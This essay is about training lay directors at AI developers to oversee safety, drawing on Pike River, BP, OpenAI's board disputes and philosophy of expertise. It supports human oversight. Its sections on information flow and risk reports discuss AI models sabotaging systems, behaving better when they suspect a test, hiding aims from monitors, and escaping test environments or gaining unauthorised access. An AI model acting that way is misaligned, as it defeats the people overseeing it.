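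Plaisance and Kennedy set a lower standard for interactional expertise than Collins and Evans do. They wanted the term to cover anyone able to "interact interestingly and productively" with specialists, and a good induction could bring a director to that level. Collins and Evans, replying partly to them, call this version "lite" and fear that people will use it to justify technical interventions by outsiders who don't understand the subject. Newly inducted directors should take that concern seriously, because they will know enough to notice that an answer is incomplete but seldom enough to overrule the person who gave it.

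### Programmes for directors and other lay overseers

The best-known British checklist comes from Derek Higgs's 2003 review of non-executive directors, which the government had commissioned. The Financial Reporting Council's *Good Practice Suggestions from the Higgs Report* (2006) reproduces it. Induction should help new directors do three things:

- understand the company and its markets, including its products, main risks, performance measures and regulation
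- get to know its people, by meeting senior managers, visiting sites away from headquarters and joining strategy days
- learn about its main outside relationships, with auditors, customers, suppliers and shareholders

The Council warns companies not to overload new directors with documents, and suggests giving them a list of everything available so that they can ask for items early. But it doesn't set a number of hours for induction or a way to check what the director has learned. Its sample appointment letter has a blank for the days a director must give each month "after the induction phase", but none for the time the induction itself takes. The checklist has only one line on products, which may be enough for a supermarket, but a lay director at an AI developer has to learn mostly about the product.

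Later guidance has not filled this gap. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Induction of directors* keeps Higgs's three aims and adds two about how to be a director, which are to understand the director's role and the framework within which the board operates. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute, notes that the Council has since replaced the Higgs suggestions with its own Guidance on Board Effectiveness, which it updated in 2018.

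The American nuclear industry has a training conference for directors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a safety body the industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, runs it with Emory University's Goizueta Business School. According to Emory Executive Education's *Goizueta Directors Institute*, the thirteenth conference ran from the evening of 1 April 2025 to the early afternoon of 3 April and cost $5,000. Company and INPO leaders taught practical methods of oversight, what is special about nuclear power, and how to strengthen a safety culture while increasing the value of the company's plants. The announcement includes no test for the directors and no results from earlier conferences.

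A course of one evening, one day and one morning leaves little time to explain how a reactor works. NRECA, the national association of rural electric cooperatives, begins its own course for directors with that subject. The course covers reactor types, safety, cost, regulation and waste, and aims to give directors baseline knowledge without promoting nuclear power. An AI developer's safety committee needs to be taught both the technology and how to oversee it, because directors who have learned only about oversight won't know which matters to examine.

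Project LEAD is the closest model for teaching lay people to judge research. The National Breast Cancer Coalition, an American campaign group, created it for activists, many of them patients, who would sit on panels that review research. It grew out of sessions in 1994 in which scientists including the geneticist Francis Collins taught the coalition's own board statistics, the study of disease in populations, and basic biology, as Kay Dickersin recalls in the Cancer History Project's *How NBCC started Project LEAD to teach science to breast cancer patients*. Dickersin, an epidemiologist and breast cancer patient who helped to found the course, says students needed to avoid being "snowed", or overwhelmed by confident technical talk, but didn't need to become "mini-scientists".

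*Development and implementation of a science training course for breast cancer activists* (Dickersin, Braun and colleagues, 2001) describes a five-day course that the National Breast Cancer Coalition held four times a year. Students attended lectures, worked through problems in small groups, critiqued published studies, acted out meetings and did homework. In The Oncology Nurse's *Project LEAD* (2013), a student describes preparing with reading and a six-part online course on evidence in health care, then working 12 to 14 hours a day during the course, or 60 to 70 hours in all. The course now lasts six days, according to the coalition's *Project LEAD*.

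Students had the most trouble when the evidence contradicted something they had campaigned for. Many had worked to bring mobile mammogram units to their towns, and the teachers spent a long time explaining why screening might be less effective than the students had believed. A director from the technology industry may find it just as hard to accept evidence against a product they admire.

### How much training helps

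In course evaluations, Dickersin and colleagues found that Project LEAD's students had gained knowledge, confidence and skill in judging studies. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the students made better decisions on review panels afterwards.

Andejeski, Bisceglio and colleagues (2002), in *Quantitative impact of including consumers in the scientific review*, studied review panels in a US Defense Department programme, where 85 breast cancer survivors and 638 scientists scored 2,190 research proposals from 1.0 (best) to 5.0. The survivors' votes left the final score unchanged for 76.2 per cent of the proposals and moved it by more than 0.1 for only 13. Afterwards, 83.9 per cent of the scientists said that having survivors on the panels was beneficial.

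The result suggests that lay members can take part in technical reviews without distorting them, but it provides less evidence about whether they improve the reviews. The 42 panels averaged two survivors and fifteen scientists each, so if the final score was a simple average, the survivors' scores had to differ from the scientists' by about 0.85 of a point to move that score by 0.1. The survivors may also have deferred to the scientists. However, the Breast Cancer Research Program, which ran the panels, reports that the same features of a proposal influenced both groups to a similar extent, which makes simple deference less likely. The study did not test Project LEAD, which only began in 1995, the year of the funding round.

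Surveys of hospital boards suggest that directors with little training may overrate their expertise. Jha and Epstein surveyed the chairs of non-profit American hospital boards for *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (2010) and found that few reported any dedicated training in quality of care. CMA Australia, an accountants' body, puts the share of boards with such training at under a third. Yet nearly three-quarters of the 722 chairs who replied said their board had moderate or substantial expertise in the subject (HealthLeaders Media, *Half of Nonprofit Hospital Boards Don't Value Clinical Quality as Top Concern*, 2009). The figure was 87 per cent at the hospitals with the best quality scores and 66 per cent at those with the worst. Nash and Totten (2010) add that 58 per cent of chairs at low-scoring hospitals thought their hospital was better than the typical American one.

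Jha and Epstein did not claim that expertise caused the better scores, and boards at better hospitals may have more time to learn. Jha later led a similar survey in England, to which 132 of 171 hospital chairs replied. The English chairs had more expertise in quality of care than the Americans and spent more time on it, but they too greatly overestimated how well their hospitals performed. Knowing more about a subject evidently does not stop directors from overrating their own organisation, so an induction needs to include tests that a director can fail.

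### A 40-hour programme

The first members of OpenAI's committee could learn from its opening 90-day review, but members who join later miss it. The hypothetical programme below gives a new lay member 40 hours of preparation over 90 days. No study has established the right number of hours.

| Part | Days | Hours | Leader | Check of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How developers train a model | 1–20 | 8 | University researcher without ties to the company | Explain it to another lay director for ten minutes without notes, while the researcher counts the errors |
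| A system card with its author | 15–30 | 5 | The employee who wrote it | Take one claim in a different card and list what is missing from the evidence |
| A system card with a critic | 30–45 | 5 | Outside researcher chosen by the committee | Summarise the dispute on one page that both the critic and the card's author accept as fair |
| Watching a safety evaluation | 40–55 | 6 | The company's testers | Read the logs of two failed attempts and say which one failed because of a fault in the test |
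| Meeting safety staff without executives | 50–65 | 5 | The new director | Find where the latest risk report deals with each doubt the staff raised, or note that it doesn't |
| Studying one incident | 60–75 | 5 | The committee's chair | Use only the facts known beforehand to say what the committee should have asked for |
| A rehearsed release decision | 80–90 | 6 | Outside specialist | Find a planted flaw and pick out the claim that needs an expert |

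The first part consists of three two-hour lessons and two hours of reading on how developers build a model. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. They then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, and reward it for completing tasks. Finally, they add filters and instructions. A director who knows this order can see why test results from an early version may not apply to the finished product, since later training can add an ability or make the model refuse requests it once accepted.

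The director and the system card's author should study one section of the card closely, such as the tests of hacking ability. The director spends the first two hours reading. The author then spends two hours explaining each result, including the task, the tools the model had, the number of attempts it made, and what the author left out for lack of space, which leaves the last hour for the check.

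The session with the critic follows the same timetable but uses a card that the critic has publicly faulted. The author and the critic both check the director's summary of their disagreement. If each recognises their own position in it, the director has understood the disagreement. A summary that only the author accepts probably repeats the company's case.

An evaluation can run for days, so the director watches for three hours and spends another three on a briefing and the logs. Before the evaluation starts, the director writes down a predicted score and the reason for it. If the director expects the model to solve two of ten hacking tasks and it solves seven, the testers can explain what the director missed, perhaps that the model now runs its own programs and corrects its mistakes.

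The five hours with safety staff allow four one-hour conversations and an hour to write them up. The director chooses the people from a full staff list and includes at least one junior tester. The director shouldn't record who said what, because employees will speak less freely if a manager might later read the notes.

The chair picks an incident, at this company or another, in which a model behaved unexpectedly or a safeguard failed. The director first reads only what employees knew before the harm occurred, because hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The director then lists what the committee should have asked for and compares the list with the findings of the later investigation.

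The rehearsal uses an invented model and a short set of papers containing two flaws. One is plain, such as a table of results from the wrong version of the model, and the director should find it without help. The other is technical, and to pass, the director must recognise that the claim needs an expert. The director spends two hours reading, three in a meeting where other board members play the managers, and one on the outside specialist's comments.

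Some senior people will dislike being tested. Under the Higgs suggestions, the results of a director's annual performance evaluation stay between the director and the chair, and the same rule would suit these tests. A director who fails a test would repeat that part of the induction, perhaps with a different teacher, before voting on a release.

If a new member spends three hours a week on board work, which was OpenAI's figure in 2022, the 90-day induction programme would take up all of that time. The appointment letter should therefore state the induction hours separately, and the committee should avoid starting a new member just before a major release.

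### Who writes the syllabus

Management usually writes the induction programme, because it has the documents and knows the staff. The Higgs suggestions recommend that the chair of the board lead the induction and the company secretary arrange it. At Anthropic, that would put Daniela Amodei, who is both president and chair, in charge of preparing the directors who oversee her. The chair of the safety committee is a better choice to lead the induction.

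Managers can slant a new director's syllabus without meaning to. When looking for a good example, they tend to pick a test that worked, a model that turned out to be safe and an employee who explains things well. The director also learns the company's vocabulary as if it were the field's. If the company calls a category of failures "unexpected behaviour", the director may never learn that outside researchers treat some of these failures as attempts by the model to deceive its testers.

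Company employees lead only 11 of the programme's 40 hours, those on the system card and the evaluation, because nobody else has the knowledge to teach them. The committee chooses the teachers and materials for the rest and pays any outside teachers from its own budget.

Teaching by outsiders can be biased or inconsistent. Project LEAD's founders first planned to recruit local scientists and doctors to teach in each city, but soon found that some taught their own opinions, for instance on hormone therapy, instead of what the evidence supported. A small permanent group of teachers gave better and more consistent lessons. Funders can also have an interest in what is taught, and the cancer division of the drug company Novartis helped to fund the 2013 course. A safety committee could use the same few teachers for every new member, ask them to declare any work for AI developers, and review what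 they teach.

### Keeping the knowledge current

Parts of an induction in AI go out of date within months. The reasons a test can miss an ability, or a report can leave out a tester's doubt, change slowly. But the leading tests, the abilities of the newest models and the safeguards people have learned to defeat can all change within a director's first year. The committee should date every page of this fast-changing material and have an outside specialist replace it every quarter.

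Directors also need to keep talking to specialists. Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise decays or becomes distorted without regular contact with people who do the work, though they say the idea still needs testing. Collins's own knowledge of gravitational-wave physics slipped only a little over ten years, but he stayed in touch with the physicists during that time. Project LEAD's organisers offer graduates mentoring and advanced sessions, according to slides published by AHRQ, a US government health agency.

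An hour a month with a researcher, on top of management's regular reports, would serve the same purpose for a safety committee. Every member, including long-standing ones, should also repeat the evaluation visit and the rehearsed decision each year, which together take 12 hours. The rehearsal needs new papers each time, based on the kind of model the company expects to release next.

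## How safety information reaches the board

Even after an induction, directors learn about a particular model mainly from board papers, and several people handle a test result before it reaches the board.

### From a test log to a board paper

In an invented example, an AI developer tests whether a new model can break into a company's computer network without human help. The developer's safety framework sets the capability threshold at a success rate of 20 per cent. An engineer gives the model 50 attempts with the usual tools, and it succeeds once. She suspects that it loses track of what it has already tried, so she adds a program that keeps notes for it and runs ten more attempts, of which four succeed. During two of the failures, the model writes that it is probably taking a test.

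| Day | Document | What it contains | What the writer left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer's log | All 60 attempts, the notes program and the model's two remarks | Nothing |
| 4 | Team's weekly summary | 1 success in 50 with the usual tools, 4 in 10 with notes; a recommendation to repeat the second test | The two remarks, which the engineer passed to another team |
| 12 | Draft risk report | 5 successes in 60 attempts, or 8 per cent, with a footnote about the tools | The separate result for the notes program; the recommendation |
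| 20 | Summary for executives | "Below the threshold" | The footnote and the number of attempts |
| 27 | Board paper | A green mark beside "cyber" | Every figure |

The 8 per cent figure is correct but of little use, because a real attacker would give the model the notes program. The result that matters is four successes in ten attempts, but with so small a sample the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The company therefore does not yet know whether the model has crossed the threshold, though the green mark will lead directors to think it does know.

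Nobody in this example lied. The team didn't repeat the second test because it had moved on to a newer version of the model, and each writer cut what the next reader didn't seem to need. The delay also causes problems. If managers plan to release the model on day 30 and a director asks the right question on day 27, the testers have three days to answer it.

Two standing requests would give the directors most of the information they lost, and neither requires any knowledge of hacking. They could ask for the model's highest success rate with any set of tools, including the number of attempts, and for a list of follow-up tests that the testers recommended but nobody has run.

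### Why a chief executive may tell the board less

A chief executive may also have a reason to keep a finding from the board. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; final version 2007) analyses that reason. In the paper's model, a board advises the chief executive and monitors him, which means it can block his project and impose its own. Directors do both jobs better when they are well informed, and they depend on him for much of their information. If he tells them more, he gets better advice, but he also makes it easier for them to overrule him.

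A simplified version of the argument needs four quantities. Let *B* be what the chief executive gains from staying in control, and *A* the value to him of well-informed advice. Let *p* be the chance that the board overrules him if he tells it little, and *q* the higher chance if he tells it everything. Suppose that uninformed advice is worth nothing to him, and that he benefits from advice only when he keeps control. Then he can expect (1 − *p*)*B* if he says little and (1 − *q*)(*B* + *A*) if he discloses, so he discloses only if

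*A* > *B*(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *q*).

If *B*, the value of control to him, is 10, he discloses to an easygoing board (*p* = 10 per cent, *q* = 30 per cent) when its advice is worth more than about 2.9. He discloses to a strict board (*p* = 20 per cent, *q* = 60 per cent) only when its advice is worth more than 10, the value of control itself.

Lay directors are at a particular disadvantage in getting safety information. A chief executive with a staff of AI researchers can expect little technical advice from a retired judge, whose vote still counts as much as any other director's, so he has less reason to be open with the judge about technical matters. The chief executive may still want the judge's advice on a lawsuit, and will probably be more open about that.

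Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may do better with a friendlier board that monitors less, because the chief executive will talk to it. This makes sense for decisions such as whether to enter a new market, but a safety committee exists to monitor. They also consider countries such as Germany, where one board manages the company and another supervises it. Managers there can speak freely to their advisers because the advisers do not monitor them. An AI developer could similarly have its safety committee monitor and the rest of the board advise, though directors who sit on both the committee and the board would still know in one meeting what they had heard in the other.

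The committee can instead depend less on the chief executive for information. In the model, sometimes only he has it, and sometimes the board has it too. The more often directors can learn the same facts from someone else, the less he gains by withholding them.

This is theory, and the paper does not test it on safety decisions. The simple version above also leaves out punishment for concealment. Adams and Ferreira assume such punishment would work poorly because part-time directors may not know what information they lack. A director can notice that a report is missing only if someone had promised it.

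### Pike River

New Zealand's Pike River coal mine exploded on 19 November 2010, killing 29 men. Coal gives off methane, which explodes easily when it makes up between 5 and 15 per cent of the air. The Pike River Royal Commission, the official inquiry, counted 21 reports by workers of methane at explosive levels in the 48 days before the explosion, and 27 reports of lower but potentially dangerous levels. The reports continued until the morning of the disaster.

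Much of this information stopped well below the board. Managers had the reports, but nobody brought them together and analysed them for the executives. Neville Rockhouse, the safety and training manager, sometimes worked 60 to 80 hours a week. He had no authority over other departments, and when he pointed out that the mine had no second way out, nobody fixed the problem.

The Pike River Royal Commission found that apparently none of the directors had worked in underground coal mining. They had experience in other fields. John Dow, the chairman, had spent his career in metal mining, and Raymond Meyer, who sat with him on the board's health, safety and environment committee, was a mechanical engineer.

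Each month the board received a report from the mine with a section on safety, which mainly covered injury rates and working time lost to accidents. Dow testified that the board was getting "quite a lot of good information". The Pike River Royal Commission disagreed, finding that the figures gave directors some insight but little help in judging the risk of a catastrophe. The board seems to have received no evidence that the ventilation and gas monitoring worked, and no analysis of near misses (incidents that could easily have caused serious harm).

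Two outside reviews in 2010 could have given the board the information it lacked. Hawcroft, which assessed risks for the company's insurers, rated a methane explosion as "possible" and repeated its advice from the year before that the company needed a broad assessment of the mine's risks. Dow knew of the survey but had not read it, and nobody briefed the board on it. David Stewart, a mining consultant, visited the mine eight times and found serious problems in safety-critical systems. Dow had referred Stewart to the managers after a colleague warned him about the mine. He asked Stewart in conversation how the work had gone but never asked for the written reports. Rockhouse did not see the reports either.

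The safety committee should have met every six months, but it had not met for 13 months, apart from a discussion at the last board meeting before the explosion. Dow explained this by saying that the whole board was taking more interest in safety. The committee had recommended outside audits of the safety systems, but then agreed to wait, as managers wanted, until the systems had settled down. Dow thought that managers with concerns could raise them with him, for example at company dinners or barbecues.

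Douglas White, the general manager, attended his first board meeting on 15 November, four days before the explosion. When the directors questioned him about safety, he told them that gas was "more a nuisance and daily operational consideration than a significant problem". The directors had no figures to check this against, although methane had passed 5 per cent six times in five days of the previous month.

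When the commissioners showed Dow those readings, he called them a matter for managers at the mine and said he would have expected the managers to tell the board at its next meeting. He said he was comfortable with the reporting. Barrett reports in *'Horrified' Pike chairman admits failures*, a news story from the hearings, that Dow conceded the system had failed because the board did not know. The commissioners concluded that Dow had assumed things were under control unless somebody told him otherwise.

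Gordon Ward, the chief executive until September 2010, refused to give evidence to the commission, so its account lacks his explanation of what he told the directors. The account is clearer about what the directors failed to do. Even without a mining degree, they could have read the Hawcroft survey, held the committee's meetings and requested a monthly count of methane readings above 5 per cent.

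### BP's injury rates

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170. After an urgent recommendation from the US Chemical Safety Board, BP formed and paid for an eleven-member outside panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state.

The Baker Panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one or two people. Process safety concerns keeping dangerous materials inside tanks and pipes, where a failure can kill many people at once. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. The panel found that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving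 personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance" (quoted in Izundu, *Oil & Gas Journal*).

The injury figures may have been accurate, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about the risk of a major explosion. The mistake is easy to make because small accidents happen often enough for a company to count them every month. A record without explosions would not have been much better evidence. If a refinery's chance of a major explosion rises from 1 to 3 per cent a year, its chance of getting through the next five years without one falls only from about 95 to 86 per cent, so the directors would most likely see the same clean record as before.

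An AI developer can repeat BP's mistake by relying on the share of harmful requests its model refuses. If that share rises from 98 to 99.5 per cent, ordinary users will probably see less harmful material. But a committee can learn little from the increase about whether a patient expert could get the model's help with a weapon, or whether the model would follow instructions when it controls the company's computers.

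The panel recommended that the board itself monitor refinery safety. According to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*, the board was to hire an independent monitor for at least five years and publish yearly reports on process safety. The CSB also asked for a new director with expertise in process safety, a better system for reporting incidents, and new indicators. These reforms concentrated on the refineries, but in April 2010 an explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired. A committee that responds to one accident can focus too narrowly on the part of the business where it happened.

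### What OpenAI's former directors say they were told

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher who was then an outside director, testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the trial for The Verge. Her video deposition, which the jury saw in May 2026, was for *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit mission. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and she came to believe that Sam Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she described this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

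Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, supported part of this account. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Three board members, including Altman, worked at OpenAI, so the complaint can only be that the outside directors did not know about the release.

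A more serious allegation concerns safety approvals. In a 2024 podcast, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, leaving directors unable to judge how well they worked. Tasha McCauley, a third former director, gave an example in her deposition. According to the website Sarkari Forms, she testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and had misstated the position of OpenAI's legal department. The dispute was about whether the model needed approval from the internal safety board before launch. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley also described growing doubts about whether the directors were really overseeing the commercial business.

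Altman said in 2024 that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. According to Lopatto, he testified at the trial that his dismissal had completely shocked him. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's new board, responded to Toner's podcast by saying he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. He pointed to an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct did not require it.

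WilmerHale's finding is about why the directors dismissed Altman, and it doesn't contradict Toner's account of what they had known about ChatGPT. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't see how far the lawyers looked into what the directors had known.

The former directors have a stake in how these events are judged. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and have reason to defend the vote. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner and other former insiders to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Still, two directors from different sides of the dispute said under oath that the board was not told about ChatGPT before its launch, so that part of the account is fairly strong. The evidence about the safety approvals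 is weaker without the written messages and approval records.

Managers may have thought the launch did not need the board's attention. They presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and it ran on a version of a model that developers could already use. A rule listing which launches managers had to report to the directors would have settled the question in advance, but it would not have shown how reliable an approval was. Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the internal safety board's methods had become only "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

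### Ways to get better information

A committee can choose a fixed set of indicators and require the figures at every meeting. Most of them should show whether protections work, since a developer may have no catastrophes to count. A lay committee could start with these:

- the highest success rate on each dangerous task under any set of tools, with the number of attempts
- the share of planned safety tests that the testers did not finish before the last release decision
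- the number of times people attacking the model as an exercise got past its safeguards, and how long each repair took
- the number of repairs past their deadline
- the number of times a model acted outside its instructions during the company's own work

Staff soon learn to improve the figure for a safety measure without improving safety. If the committee counts overdue repairs, for example, managers can reduce the count by extending deadlines. The committee should therefore approve any change to a definition or deadline, and have somebody outside the safety teams check one figure against the original records each quarter. It also needs an outside specialist to help choose the measures and revise them every year, because lay members may not think of the most important one. A rise in reported near misses may mean only that employees are more willing to report them, so the committee should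 ask why the number rose before praising or blaming anyone.

Directors need to hear about serious incidents before the next board meeting. At the Pike River mine, a board that met monthly could have missed a dozen readings of explosive methane levels between meetings. A safety committee might require a short notice within 24 hours if a model gets out of a test environment, gains access that nobody gave it, or defeats a safeguard after release, and a fuller account within 14 days. Managers can evade the rule by calling the event a minor fault, or by counting the time only from when they confirm what happened, so the count should start when any employee first suspects an incident. Early notices will often contain mistakes, and if directors punish people for them, future notices will be late and contain little detail. For the worst incidents, the committee may also want an outside review.

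The head of safety should meet the committee without other managers at every regular meeting. If they meet only on request, asking for a meeting looks like an accusation. A head of safety whose pay and job depend on the chief executive may still say the same things in private as in front of the chief executive, so no one should be able to dismiss the head of safety or cut their pay without the committee's agreement. The head of safety may also lack information the directors need. Had Pike River's directors met the safety manager, Rockhouse, alone, they would have heard about the missing second exit but not about Stewart's findings, because Rockhouse did not know about them. Directors should ask which documents and staff the head of safety has requested and not received.

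A channel that takes employees' concerns straight to directors helps with problems that the head of safety has missed or created. California's rules on anonymous reporting already require something close to this. Employees won't use the channel if they think managers can identify them from the details, which is often easy in a team of six. Someone outside management should receive the messages and agree with the sender what to pass on. The committee should also tell all staff, in general terms, what it did about past reports. A lack of reports is hard to interpret, so a director can ask a few junior testers whether they know how to use the channel and whether they would.

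Visits let directors see work that no paper describes, but managers can choose what the directors see. Pike River's board sometimes met at the mine, and Rockhouse made presentations to the safety committee there, yet the directors learned nothing about the methane readings. A director visiting an AI developer could ask for the full list of tests on the day and pick the most recent one that went wrong. The director could then spend an hour with the person who ran it and compare their account with the one in the last board paper.

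Directors can also set rules for what the papers contain. The committee can allow anyone who worked on the tests and disagrees with the conclusion to add up to 150 words, which managers may answer but not edit. If nobody does, the paper should list who had the chance. This is a better rule than requiring each paper to state how sure its writers are and what the strongest objection is, because writers will soon paste a standard sentence about uncertainty into every paper.

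### A risk report on one page

In October 2025 Anthropic published its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial run for the risk reports that its policy would later require. The report covers the risk that a model might, on its own initiative, misuse its access to an organisation's systems and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It is long and technical, so the middle column below drafts a one-page version for directors. The last column shows what a lay reader would miss by reading only that page.

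| Part of the page | Draft text | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The committee must decide whether the company may keep relying on this conclusion, and until what date. | Little, since this is a judgement for directors |
| Conclusion | The risk of sabotage that contributes to a catastrophe is very low but not negligible. | A sense of scale. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. |
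| Reasons | We found no sign that the model consistently pursues dangerous goals. It probably lacks the skill for complicated sabotage that nobody notices. Our monitoring would catch some attempts. | How much weight each reason carries, and whether all three could fail together. A model that hid its aims from testers might also hide its actions from monitors. |
| Main doubt | The model may behave better when it suspects a test. | How the researchers looked for this, and how much their methods could miss |
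| Disagreement | An internal team and METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. Both accepted the overall level of risk but criticised parts of the argument. | Which parts, and whether the criticism would matter more for a stronger model |
| Limits | The report covers models in use in the summer of 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4. | How quickly the argument about lack of skill weakens as models improve |
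| For managers to add | The result that would make us withdraw this conclusion, and the employee who would report it. | The technical reasons for choosing that result |

The row on reasons loses the most information. The value of having three reasons depends on whether the same fault could defeat all of them, but a lay reader will tend to count them as three separate protections. The writer could add a sentence saying whether one fault could do this, but the committee would still need a specialist to check it.

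The last row matters because the argument holds only for a limited time. If the company's confidence rests partly on the model's lack of skill, each more capable model weakens the argument, even if nobody finds a new problem. Directors can ask the company for an expiry date even if they can't calculate it themselves.

Somebody who did not write the risk report should draft the page, and a tester should confirm that it is fair. The committee's chair should also assign each member a different section of the report to read in full before the meeting. A member who finds a serious doubt in that section that is missing from the page can ask the drafter why.

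## How lay directors can judge claims they cannot check

A director who asks why a summary leaves out a serious doubt may get a technical reply. The head of testing might say that the problem appeared only under one unusual setting and that later runs resolved it. The director can't rerun the tests but still has to decide whether to believe this.

Indirect assessment means judging an expert's claim by evidence other than its technical content, such as the expert's track record and interests, and whether independent experts agree. Patients do this when two doctors give them different advice.

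### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that novices who lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have grounds for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. He listed five kinds of evidence they could use:

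- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

To explain how far arguments can help, Goldman divides an expert's claims into esoteric ones, which a novice can't check, and exoteric ones, which a novice can. In a risk report, the claim that a model's reasoning shows no sign of a hidden ability is esoteric. The claim that the testers used the version the company plans to release is exoteric, because a director can compare the version numbers.

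Technical arguments depend mostly on claims that only specialists can check, so directors can seldom follow one to its conclusion. But they can observe how the experts respond to each other. If managers can answer every objection a critic raises, and the critic can't answer the managers' evidence, Goldman would take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the managers know the subject better.

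A safety committee could list each objection, the managers' reply and the critic's opinion of that reply. At an AI developer, managers can win an argument just because an outside critic has not seen the company's results. The committee should therefore separate the objections that the critic withdrew after seeing evidence from those that managers answered by citing confidential tests.

Agreement among experts is a poor guide unless they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. An expert's agreement with another expert does add evidence if she ran her own experiment, or if she studied his reasons, looked for objections he had not considered, and found that his reasons still held. Twenty researchers at an AI developer may endorse a risk report because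 they all read the same summary of the same tests. A director can ask each of them what they examined that the report's writers had not.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, since a university that awards a doctorate certifies that the holder has mastered methods its own experts accept. Credentials help a committee exclude people who only sound like experts. They are less useful for choosing between specialists in dangerous AI capabilities, because the field has few agreed methods to certify.

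### Interests and track records

Novices can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than anything else. Goldman cites a 1999 study which found that 38 per cent of new cancer drug studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because the companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. A committee can still ask its own company how often the safety team has reached a conclusion that managers did not want. If the answer is never, the committee can learn little from the team's favourable conclusions.

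Goldman advises preferring an unbiased expert to a biased one, but a safety committee will struggle to find anyone without a stake in the decision. The developer's own experts often hold its shares, and outside evaluators need its permission to see unreleased models. Critics may have public reputations to protect, or work for a competitor that would gain from a delay.

Directors can give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. A manager with a large shareholding is more believable when recommending a delay than when recommending a release. The same reasoning applies to a longtime critic who says that a safeguard works.

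Goldman also warns about biases that a whole field shares, for instance when researchers exaggerate their evidence to attract funding. Novices find these biases very hard to detect because the other experts they consult share them. In AI, companies looking for investors and safety groups looking for donors can both benefit from describing a model as powerful, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

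Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become easy for anyone to check later. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people cannot check it now, but anyone there will be able to on the day. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person has expertise, even if the novice doesn't understand the method.

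Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and a committee can't wait for someone to establish one. But it can keep a register of smaller predictions by managers, testers and outside reviewers, such as the probability that outsiders will get past a new safeguard within 30 days, or that the next model will reach a certain capability threshold.

The committee can grade these predictions with a Brier score. For each prediction, someone counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts the stated probability, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose two managers predict the same ten events, and seven happen. The first manager gave every event a 95 per cent chance and scores 0.27. The second gave every event a 70 per cent chance and scores 0.21. Giving every event a 50 per cent chance, which requires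 no knowledge, would score 0.25, better than the first manager's score.

Luck strongly affects the results of only ten predictions, so the register becomes useful only over several releases. Accuracy about frequent, minor events may also be a poor guide to accuracy about rare disasters, just as BP's injury rates did not indicate the risk of an explosion. The register is better for exposing overconfidence than for proving that someone is right about the largest risks.

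### Anderson's criteria and the problem of fluency

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, asked whether citizens who can't assess scientific reasoning can still decide which scientists to believe. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher, argued that they can, and used global warming as her test case. She proposed that laypeople consider four things:

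- **Expertise.** Active researchers in the particular speciality rank above scientists from other fields, who rank above people with no scientific training.
- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, past misconduct, selective use of data and misrepresenting opponents' arguments.
- **Responsibility.** Scientists should submit their work to review by their peers, and should not keep repeating a claim that others have refuted without answering the refutation.
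- **Consensus.** Laypeople should find out whether the experts who meet the other standards agree.

Anderson pays more attention than Goldman to how experts behave in a dispute, and directors can observe much of that behaviour themselves. Suppose testers report a way around a safeguard in March. If a manager calls the safeguard "robust" in April and again in May without mentioning the testers' finding, a director can see that something is wrong without knowing any machine learning.

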